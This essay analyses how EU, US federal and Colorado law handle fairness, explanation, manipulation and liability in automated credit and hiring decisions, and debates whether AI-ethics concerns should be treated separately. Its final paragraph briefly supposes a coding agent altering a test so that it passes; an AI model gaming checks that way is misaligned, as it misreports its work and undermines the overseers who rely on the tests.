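The 2027 dates are for Annex III uses. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will not cover a system already on the market before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union's amendment, one unit on the market is enough to qualify, so a vendor that sells a single copy of its scoring software in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were on the market earlier.

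### Discrimination law and the duty to look for bias

EU directives forbid businesses to discriminate by sex or race when they supply goods and services, including loans. They also forbid indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The unfair bank, which lends to 60 of every 100 creditworthy women and 80 of every 100 creditworthy men, could face a claim of this kind. A woman it refuses can sue, and once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to prove there was none.

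She has difficulty getting those facts. Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents about a system from the authorities that supervise AI products. But it covers only documents that the Act requires, and few of those will exist before the high-risk rules begin to apply.

The directives set no permitted gap and don't specify any of the fairness measures that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over. Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't specify one either. It requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Two providers could therefore equalise different error rates and both plausibly claim to have complied. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes another part of Article 10, which mostly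 concerns validity and requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

Article 10 is also about data, but a disparity can arise from how the bank uses the score. Suppose 60 of 100 creditworthy women and 80 of 100 creditworthy men score above 0.7, while 85 of the women and 88 of the men score above 0.6. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 would shrink the gap from 20 percentage points to 3 without any change to the data. Even if the provider had examined its data carefully, the bank's choice of 0.7 would still have produced the larger gap.

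To test for bias, a company may need sensitive information such as ethnicity or religion, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows the company to process this information when doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Sex is not one of the GDPR's specially protected categories, so the bank could already check how it treated women.

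Article 4a has applied since July 2026, but for most systems it is only a permission. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the new provision for other systems and for deployers expressly states that it creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under Article 10 from December 2027.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race and several other characteristics. Whether it also covers neutral rules with unequal effects is disputed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law against such effects, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that the Act's regulations no longer cover them. A woman refused a loan because of her sex would still have a claim, but one who could show only the gap between 60% and 80% would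 have a weaker case.

### Three duties called transparency

European law describes three duties in terms of transparency, each owed to different people. A company can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

Article 13 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the deployer can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limitations. A bank using a credit-scoring system might learn from these instructions that scores are unreliable for people with little credit history, but Article 13 does not entitle applicants to see the instructions.

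According to Mondaq, Article 50 has required organisations since August 2026 to disclose that users are interacting with an AI system, label deepfakes, and notify people when a system tries to recognise their emotions. A bank's chatbot must therefore identify itself as AI unless this is obvious. But if a model scores an applicant's form in the background, the applicant is probably not interacting with the model in the sense of Article 50. Another article will require deployers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them, but that rule is also postponed to December 2027.

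The applicant most needs the duty to explain a decision to the person affected. Her strongest right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets her ask a company whether it made an automated decision about her and, if so, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right is clearest for decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice determine how useful the right is in practice.

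The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

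The distinction that SCHUFA relied on makes sense in other contexts. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate a prediction from a recommendation, a decision and its execution, because each needs different controls. But the Court was worried that here the distinction would leave the applicant without an explanation from either company. The lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not owe her an explanation because it had decided nothing. Her position was much like that of the loan applicant whom the bank, the developer and the credit bureau sent to one another.

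The second judgment, from February 2025, was about what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

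The Court thus recognised that a company can disclose everything without explaining its decision, which is Felten's complaint about complexity. It tied the explanation to the customer's right to contest the decision, so an explanation that helps only engineers is not enough. But the judgment does not require a company to show that its rule is a good one.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, even if a person made the final choice. The affected person is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The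 right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. For this reason, an article published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 will have limited practical effect beside the GDPR.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have no effect for now. The Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that the right would start on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change that date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover the whole Act apart from the bans in Article 5. Read literally, it prevents anyone from using Article 86 against a bank's present system unless the system's design changes significantly once the high-risk rules apply. A court might read the Act more generously, since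 legislators kept the earlier start date for the right to an explanation.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically. They will have the right to an explanation, to express their point of view, and to have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC complains that people cannot see why a company made a decision or whether it was fair. BEUC wants people to get explanations that help them challenge unfair, discriminatory and mistaken decisions. An explanation of a single refusal would help most in challenging mistaken ones.

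### American credit notices and Colorado's new law

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given Americans who apply for credit a right to know why they were refused, whether by a computer or a loan officer. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving an application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The silent bank, which tells applicants only that it has declined them, would break this law unless it also told them how to get its reasons.

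However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Under the official commentary on the rules, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant in Felten's example would learn that the bank had considered the colour of her socks, but not why it mattered.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with false records. If a lender refuses an applicant partly because of a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If she disputes an entry, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. This would help the applicant remove the missed payment that was not hers, but the Act does not require the bank to reconsider her application.

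The same notice must also say that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA made a similar argument in Europe and lost. American law partly closes the resulting gap by requiring lenders to give reasons even when they rely on someone else's score.

Colorado tried to go further with a 2024 law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, write that the law's focus shifted from discrimination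 to transparency after complaints from industry and the federal government.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027, so Coloradans cannot use its new rights yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law further.

The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, homes, loans and insurance. A company must tell people beforehand that it uses one. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct false data and request a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant evidence rather than simply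 defer to the system. A loan officer with 96 seconds for each file probably wouldn't meet this standard.

These rights fit the applicant's problem well. Once the missed payment was off her file, a person at the bank would have to review her application again. But the bank owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correction does not cover scores or predictions. She also cannot sue under the new law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

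Colorado has kept procedural protections but dropped the special duty about disparities. Its general discrimination laws still apply to automated decisions, so sending good notices would not make the unfair bank's decisions lawful. A woman challenging the bank would have to bring a case under those older laws, much as she would have before 2024.

### Manipulation and human control

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to protecting human autonomy directly. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The ban, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices under the EU Artificial Intelligence*, applies whether distortion is the objective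 or the effect, so a company cannot avoid it merely by saying that it meant no harm.

But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that several conditions must all hold. The technique must materially distort behaviour by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A highlighted button might not count as manipulation, even if paying nearly twice the interest on $8,000 might count as significant harm.

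The steering bank also has a simpler defence, because its app follows a rule that a programmer wrote. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its output, so a fixed rule probably falls outside the definition. If the bank had trained a model to find the layout that sold the most expensive credit, Article 5 might apply, although the customer would see the same screen.

An EU directive that applies whether or not AI is used may help her more. Since June 2026, EU countries have been due to apply its new rules on selling financial services at a distance, which forbid online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. Countries can tackle practices such as giving some choices more prominence than others. Colorado's law would not apply to the steering bank, because it excludes advertising, marketing and product recommendations.

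From 2 December 2026, Article 5 also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if that result is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A user breaks it by using a system to make such material. The European Union's amendment lists personal autonomy among the things such images threaten. Warning users would not protect victims, who may never have used the system.

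Under GDPR Article 22, a company may make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the article to clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

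Article 22 of the GDPR limits machine autonomy, but it mainly gives people a right to be heard. It would not help a customer whom a human salesperson manipulated, or one who freely accepted an offer after an algorithm had narrowed her choices. Companies cannot avoid it by having an employee approve every output, because European regulators require the reviewer to have real influence over the result. The SCHUFA judgment makes Article 22 even harder to avoid, at least where a lender relies heavily on an outside agency's score.

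Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can understand their limitations, notice problems, override the output and stop the system. Deployers will have to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. Human reviewers have a poor record, so the effect will depend on how well organisations meet these requirements. Article 14 gives a loan applicant no right to speak to the overseer, whose job may be only to protect the bank from bad loans.

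### Who pays and who answers

The European Commission proposed two liability laws in September 2022, but the EU adopted only one. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people harmed by AI systems sue the companies at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. A job applicant could have used the directive to sue if recruitment software had discriminated against them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Claimants must still prove fault and causation under each country's rules.

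The revised Product Liability Directive remains in force and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Matthias's argument would therefore not defeat such a claim. Judges can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

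The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient who suffered a recognised psychological illness after a false cancer alarm could claim against the software's manufacturer, including for lost wages. The loan applicant could not claim, because she loses only money and opportunities when she is wrongly refused.

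The GDPR is more useful to her. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets her demand corrections. She is also entitled to compensation if she can prove that the bureau or the bank broke the GDPR and that she suffered damage as a result.

Colorado's new law also addresses disputes over who pays, but only in discrimination cases, where courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Suppose a court awards a woman $50,000 and finds the deployer, a bank, 70% at fault. The bank owes $35,000 and the developer owes $15,000. If the developer is bankrupt, she may lose its share unless other law makes the two jointly liable.

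The Colorado General Assembly also voided contract terms that require one company to pay damages for another's discriminatory acts. A developer remains liable for uses that it marketed, documented or contracted for. This rule seems aimed at vendors who advertise full automation and then rely on fine print requiring a human decision.

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to the authority that supervises AI products, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* explains. The 2026 amendment strengthened the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI on very large online platforms. The AI Office can order companies to explain their systems, inspect their premises, question staff and impose fines. It must publish its decisions on violations and name the companies.

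But a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make these binding and close the case. This may stop a harm sooner than a long dispute over fault would, but the public would learn what the company had promised and perhaps not whether it had done anything wrong. The AI Office would not usually deal with the loan applicant's bank in any case, because national financial authorities generally supervise the AI systems that financial institutions provide.

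### Where the law stops or merges two concerns

Most of these laws assume that the organisation is entitled to make the decision, so Stone and Mittelstadt's question about legitimacy gets little attention. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, for example, a bank will have to assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but it will not have to show that anyone authorised it to judge people in this way.

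Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, as well as predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. These uses are unlawful however accurate the software is. The ban on crime prediction does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, so police can still use many kinds of AI. Under GDPR Article 22, a legislature can authorise an automated decision, but a contract can also provide the basis for one, so a private lender rarely needs a legislature's permission.

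The law on validity is also limited. Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no minimum and relies on technical standards that were not ready in 2026. The law also does little for Maria, whose job website showed her only office work until she stopped wanting to be an electrician. An EU law on online services requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations without profiling. That version might show her other jobs, but only if she thought to switch to it.

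Some laws also combine separate concerns in their wording. Under a single principle, the GDPR requires companies to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The steering bank's app was manipulative even though its small print was accurate, but a company reading this principle might infer that disclosing its use of someone's data makes that use fair.

Article 10 of the AI Act uses "biases" for both errors that endanger health and errors that lead to discrimination. An oxygen monitor that misread everyone by the same amount could endanger patients without treating any group worse. A provider that only compared results between groups would miss the danger.

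The Act uses "autonomy" just as loosely. It defines an AI system partly by its varying levels of autonomy, meaning independence from people, while the 2026 amendment refers to the personal autonomy of people in faked images. One of the Act's introductory recitals combines respect for personal autonomy and human control over the system under "human agency and oversight". The steering bank has complete control over its app, so it could meet the requirement for human control while violating the one for personal autonomy.

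In Colorado, any breach of the new law counts as a deceptive trade practice. A bank that openly refused to let a human review its decisions might therefore commit a deceptive trade practice even if it misled no one. The legislature chose this label so that the attorney general could use existing enforcement powers under the state's consumer protection law.

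## The case against separating the concerns

The GDPR puts fairness and transparency into one principle, which is a mistake only if the two are worth keeping apart. Some scholars doubt that anyone can separate such concerns, while others think that separating them is possible but harmful.

### Do the concerns depend on one another?

Nobody can tell whether a bank treats women worse than men if the bank hides its records, and blaming an official for a decision requires knowing who made it. A regulator who gives up on transparency therefore seems to give up on fairness and responsibility too. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study that examined models for predicting juvenile reoffending using LIME, which estimates how much each factor contributed to a prediction. The study found that the models relied largely on facts that do not change over time, and the explanations were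 "essential in revealing the bias" of all the models. People who write AI principles also tend to pair explainability with fairness. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of the 28 sets of principles that dealt with explainability in one survey also dealt with fairness.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo made a broader case in 2016, quoted by Tsamados and colleagues, that the ethics of data, algorithms and practices are "obviously intertwined", so digital ethics must deal with all three together. But Floridi and Taddeo also call the three distinct lines of research, and none of them corresponds to a single complaint. For example, the stray missed payment in the loan applicant's file is a problem with data, while the bank's failure to correct it is a problem with its practices. Floridi and Taddeo give a good reason to study the whole field, but that doesn't mean it contains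 only one problem.

Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 papers by professional philosophers on the ethics of AI agents. The title refers to the software engineering rule that each part of a program should do one job. They grouped the philosophers' concerns under eight themes and derived seven research questions for software engineers. Four of the questions drew on two or more themes, and they take this overlap as a sign that the concerns have no clear boundaries. One of these questions is whether developers who rely on coding agents become less able to notice ethical issues. It involves dependence on AI, control over it and moral learning.

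However, they mainly argue against separating ethics from the rest of software development. They argue that a team cannot put ethics into its own module, because ethical choices come up throughout the work. For example, an agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long to keep users' data and whether blind people can use the new screen. This is convincing, but privacy and accessibility can still be different concerns, and a question can draw on two themes only if the themes are distinct.

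The best reply to the argument from dependence is that one thing can be a means to another without being the same thing. This is clearest when the means fails. Suppose the unfair bank, which turns away creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, gives an inspector a list of the factors behind each decision. The lists include debts, income and years of mortgage payments, but never sex, because the model does not use it. An inspector who checks only whether sex is listed will find nothing wrong, although the gap exists because many of the women's mortgages were in their husbands' names. *Beyond XAI* reports a similar criticism of research on bias in language software, most of which relied on methods that list factors.

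Full explanations failed to reveal the unfairness, but the inspector could find the gap by counting loans. The bank could then shrink it by lowering its threshold, without telling anyone more about the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that explanations produced afterwards, by people who cannot see inside a model, cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. It also treats the fairness of explanations as separate from the fairness of decisions. For example, a bank might lend to women and men at equal rates, yet give the real reason to 90 of every 100 men it refuses and only 60 of every 100 women.

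A defender of the argument can answer that counting loans is also a kind of transparency, since somebody has to see the records. That is true, and probably every remedy requires somebody to know something. But an inspector needs only totals and the applicant needs to know about only one entry in her file, so neither has to wait for the bank to be transparent in general. Tsamados and colleagues also warn that more information can overwhelm users and make a system more opaque to them.

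### Definitions that take sides

Separating the concerns requires defining each one. People disagree deeply about fairness and autonomy, so a definition may settle the argument in one side's favour while seeming only to clarify the terms.

In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) define fairness in two ways. Under individual fairness, the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the largest share of individuals, which they equate with maximising overall accuracy. Under group fairness, the fairest model has similar error rates for each group. The table applies both definitions to a bank with 900 male and 100 female applicants.

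| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about men | 855 of 900 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Right about women | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Right overall | 91.5% | 90% |
| Fairer by the definition of | individual fairness | group fairness |

A bank that adopts the first definition will choose a model that is wrong about 40 women over one that is wrong about 10, even though both definitions look technical and neither refers to a conflict of interest.

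A definition can also exclude a complaint altogether. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) discusses companies that use models trained on other people's data to predict private facts, such as a job applicant's pregnancy. If privacy means control over the data you hand over, the applicant has no privacy complaint, because she handed over nothing about her pregnancy. Mühlhoff calls what she has lost "predictive privacy". He argues that the usual definition reflects a liberal assumption that privacy is each person's own affair, even though one person's data can expose another.

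The methods of machine learning may also influence which definitions people choose. *Data justice and data solidarity* suggests that they could draw researchers towards ideas of fairness that can be formalised, although justice may require more. Narayanan argues that correcting discrimination is never neutral. A lender's income requirement looks neutral, but some people will consider it discriminatory if certain groups find it much harder to get well-paid jobs. How far a lender should compensate for this is a question of values that no definition can settle scientifically.

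All this is a strong case against presenting one definition as the obvious one, but a weaker case against separation, because people can distinguish two concerns without defining either. Two directors may disagree about whether Model A or Model B is fairer and still agree that an applicant can't learn from either model why the bank refused her.

People can also disagree about where the line between concerns falls, since lawyers who work on due process count giving reasons as part of fairness. Describing the complaints in plainer terms can avoid this dispute. "She wants to know the reasons" and "she wants the same chance as a man with her record" are different demands, whichever of them is called "fairness". Refusing to define the word would not keep the bank neutral, because an engineer will choose between the two models if the directors don't.

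### Agreeing without agreeing why

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended what he calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. Suppose a bank's directors are voting on whether to give reasons to every applicant it refuses. One thinks silence is disrespectful, another expects the reasons to expose mistakes, and a third wants fewer phone calls. All three vote in favour. If an ethicist had insisted that they first decide whether the policy was about autonomy, responsibility or cost, they might not have reached agreement.

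Medicine offers some support for this. Cheong and colleagues quote a description of ethical principles as a framework that people who hold different moral theories can partly agree on, and they note that such principles have helped medical professionals make difficult decisions.

Narayanan finds a similar idea in a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom on how officials make policy. In Lindblom's account, officials compare specific policies and agree on one directly, rather than first agreeing on their values and then looking for the best way to serve them. They often learn how much speed they would give up for accuracy only when they have to choose between two policies.

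Narayanan uses American policy on Covid-19 vaccines as an example of a decision that accommodated many values at once. One study argued that giving scarce vaccines to the most socially active people would save far more lives than giving them to the oldest. But this approach might have rewarded risky behaviour, and many people think society has a special duty to protect the frail. The officials' policy did not maximise any one of these aims, but Narayanan and his co-authors thought it did notably well.

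In these successful cases, people agreed on something specific, such as a letter or an order of priority. With AI principles, people usually accept the word "fairness" but disagree about what to do. A Dutch public-sector worker, quoted in *Paper vs. practice*, said in 2021 that the lofty concepts were familiar, "but the question is: 'yes but how?'" The website AI Myths argues that companies and governments find it far easier to sign vague principles than to change what they do, and that the principles would provoke more heated disagreement if they had serious legal consequences. This fits what happened in Colorado, where the legislature dropped a legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination after industry complained.

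Software makes vagueness harder to sustain. Suppose doctors agree that both the expected benefit and the time spent waiting should count in deciding who receives a donated organ. Patient A would gain 15 years of life and has waited one year. Patient B would gain nine years and has waited five. The doctors can discuss the two patients and choose one without settling on a general formula, but a program needs a number of points for each year:

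- With one point for each year gained and one for each year waited, A has 16 points and B has 14.
- With half a point for each year gained and one for each year waited, A has 8.5 points and B has 9.5.

Agreeing that both factors matter does not determine who gets the organ. Narayanan thinks the move to algorithms in organ allocation has favoured utilitarian aims, such as saving the most years of life, with little public awareness or debate. He also warns that technologists may end up basing such choices on what is technically convenient.

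His proposal keeps some of Lindblom's method. People would discuss their values while engineers build and test the model, so they could see which patients each choice would favour. The doctors could still compare patients A and B, but they would know they were also choosing the points for everyone else.

### Who profits and who decides

Mühlhoff and Tafani object to the way experts divide AI ethics into technical topics. Tafani (2022), in *What's wrong with “AI ethics” narratives*, compares technology companies to tobacco companies that funded research to protect their business. She argues that once people discuss algorithmic fairness as an engineering problem, they stop asking whether anyone should let software judge people at all. Industry self-regulation then replaces law, she argues, and people no longer see refusal as an option. She mocks the debate about whom a self-driving car should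 hit in an unavoidable crash by imagining a dishwasher that keeps flooding the house, whose owner wants it repaired rather than made fair about whose room it floods.

Mühlhoff argues that researchers who find biases risk becoming a free bug-reporting service for the companies responsible, unless they also question what the systems are for. In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, he wants ethicists to ask who benefits from a system, who gains power, who goes unheard and which business model drives it. He also thinks some harms are visible only when added up across many people. If a lender uses predictions to overcharge each of a million customers by $2 a month, few will bother to complain, but the lender gains $24 million a year.

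An example from Narayanan shows how a technical question can hide a political one. Researchers often ask which applicants should have priority under a fixed welfare budget, but that budget also has to pay for the data and the model. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants of $1,000, and a model that identifies the neediest people costs $200,000. With the model, the city can give 800 grants, and if 90% go to people in real need, it helps 720 of them. Without the model, it can give 1,000 grants and help 750 people in real need even if only 75% of the grants reach them. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that expanding access can be better under certain conditions. A team told to make the model fair would have no reason to ask whether the city should buy it.

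Some research from within the field supports the complaint. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) examined papers from FAccT and another leading conference on AI ethics. It found that most had commendable goals but considered harm to marginalised groups only superficially, and it called for more attention to historical and structural inequalities of power.

Parts of the argument are exaggerated. Tafani claims that machine learning can't predict what a person will do any better than astrology can, but even COMPAS did better than guessing. Her argument about power doesn't depend on this claim, since a court could abuse an accurate tool too. There is also evidence that attention to bias has not crowded out all other concerns. Santa Clara University published a reply to the charge that the search for mathematical fairness had limited the imagination of ethics, law and the media. The reply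 cited news coverage of content moderation, invasions of privacy and AI's effects on labour.

The best answer to Mühlhoff and Tafani is to treat "who decides?" as a separate question, as Lazar does. If a list of concerns omits power, the obvious remedy is to add it. Questions about power may be easier to overlook when people don't separate them from other concerns. If a company can answer any objection by saying that its AI is ethical, nobody has to explain who gave the company the right to decide. But adding power to the list will not be enough if its only readers are engineers with no say over the company's purpose or budget.

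Mühlhoff and Tafani see a danger in narrow technical topics, but Narayanan sees one in a vague general topic. He thinks companies blurred a specific complaint about discrimination into "AI ethics". An essay in Public Seminar (2024) likewise describes AI ethics as a mix of perspectives, whose label different stakeholders have used to suit their own interests.

They can all be right, because companies used both a broad ethics label and narrow tools for finding bias. The Intercept (2019) lists announcements from little more than a year. In 2018, Microsoft published ethical principles that began with fairness, Facebook announced a commitment to ethical AI and a bias-detection tool called Fairness Flow, and IBM released a tool to check data and models for unwanted bias. In early 2019, Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research programme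 on fairness. These dates do not show anyone's motives, but a company with a broad label and a narrow tool can take credit for ethics in general while testing only for disparities.

If the label and the tool worked together this way, merging the concerns would not have helped, and separating them would have helped only if the company also had to list the ones it had not tested. Even then, the company might choose the list that suited it best, which critics call "ethics shopping". Floridi and Cowls tried to reduce the confusion by combining six sets of guidelines into one framework. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* criticises this approach and argues for making data ethics more political instead of improving the lists.

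### When every check passes

Separate checks can miss a wrong even when each is correct. In 1976 an American court heard the case of Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women who had lost their jobs in mass lay-offs at General Motors. As Mühlhoff recounts, nearly all the company's Black female workers were affected, but the court insisted on considering race and sex separately. General Motors had hired women for its offices, so the court found no sex discrimination. The company had also hired Black men for its factories, so the court found no race discrimination and dismissed the case.

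The same thing can happen in a bias audit. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the software advances 50 white men, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 35 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men and 42.5% for women, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is also 0.85. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but the rate for Black women is 0.7 times the rate for white men. New York's audits would reveal this because they also report rates for combinations of race and sex.

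Teams that work on different concerns can similarly miss problems, especially when a remedy for one concern affects another. Sanderson and colleagues compiled ten such interactions from published research, and the table shows five. Robustness is a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

| Pair | How they can conflict | How they can be compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and transparency | People may exploit what they learn about a system | Disclosure can expose unfairness and create pressure to fix it |
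| Fairness and privacy | Noise added to protect privacy can harm small groups most | Specially designed models can reduce the effect |
| Fairness and robustness | Defences against attacks can widen gaps between groups | A text classifier that copes with swapped words can be fairer |
| Accuracy and explainability | Developers may choose a simpler, less accurate model | A simpler second model can explain the first, though perhaps not faithfully |
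| Accuracy and privacy | Collecting less personal data can lower accuracy | Training on many computers at once can use more data in the same time |

The order of the checks can matter when fairness and privacy conflict. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers with local qualifications and 50 with foreign ones, and 80% of each group repaid. The fairness team tests a model based on these records and finds no difference between the groups. The privacy team then adds random noise, so each count of people who repaid may be wrong by up to six. The repayment rate for the larger group stays between 79.4% and 80.6%, but the rate for the smaller group could appear to be anything from 68% to 92%. At 68%, a bank with a 70% threshold might refuse everyone in the smaller group. Each team did its job, but nobody tested the model for fairness after the privacy team added the noise.

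Some trade-offs depend on how people define the concerns. Sanderson and colleagues write that adding fairness requirements never improves accuracy, whatever the definition of fairness. But under their own definition of individual fairness, the fairest model is the most accurate one, so fairness and accuracy don't conflict. The trade-off also depends on what the records measure. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a change that makes a model worse at predicting arrests could make it better at predicting crimes.

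Sanderson and colleagues' catalogue leaves out accountability, partly because it is hard to quantify and partly because it is closely associated with transparency. Both reasons are understandable, but the catalogue would not show a developer that a change had made it harder to find someone who could correct a mistake. It also summarises published findings and does not show how often development teams face conflicts between principles. Sanderson and colleagues do warn that developers may resolve these conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle override the others.

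A system can fail even if every check is done in the right order. Mühlhoff argues that predictions can help to cause what they predict, for example when a low credit score makes a poor person's life more expensive. Suppose 10 of every 100 borrowers with a certain score would default at the bank's normal interest rate, but the bank charges them a higher rate, at which 16 default. The model correctly predicts 16 defaults, so the validity team reports that it is accurate. The fairness team finds the same pattern for women and men, the letters truthfully mention the defaults, and a named official confirms that the records are correct. No team was asked whether the higher rate had caused the six extra defaults.

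Mühlhoff criticises a related division of labour, in which companies hire philosophers to supply the ethics so their developers don't have to think about it. Cheong and colleagues suggest ways to keep ethics within ordinary software work. A team can list the choices a coding agent must refer to a human, and require each proposed code change to mention every choice the task left open. It can ask for a second reviewer when a change involves one of the listed choices, and make a named person responsible for the tests, because an agent might alter a test to pass it. No study has tested these suggestions with a software team. They might catch an agent's decision to keep customers' data for ten years, but not a bank's decision to charge its poorest customers the most, unless somebody also had the job of questioning that decision.
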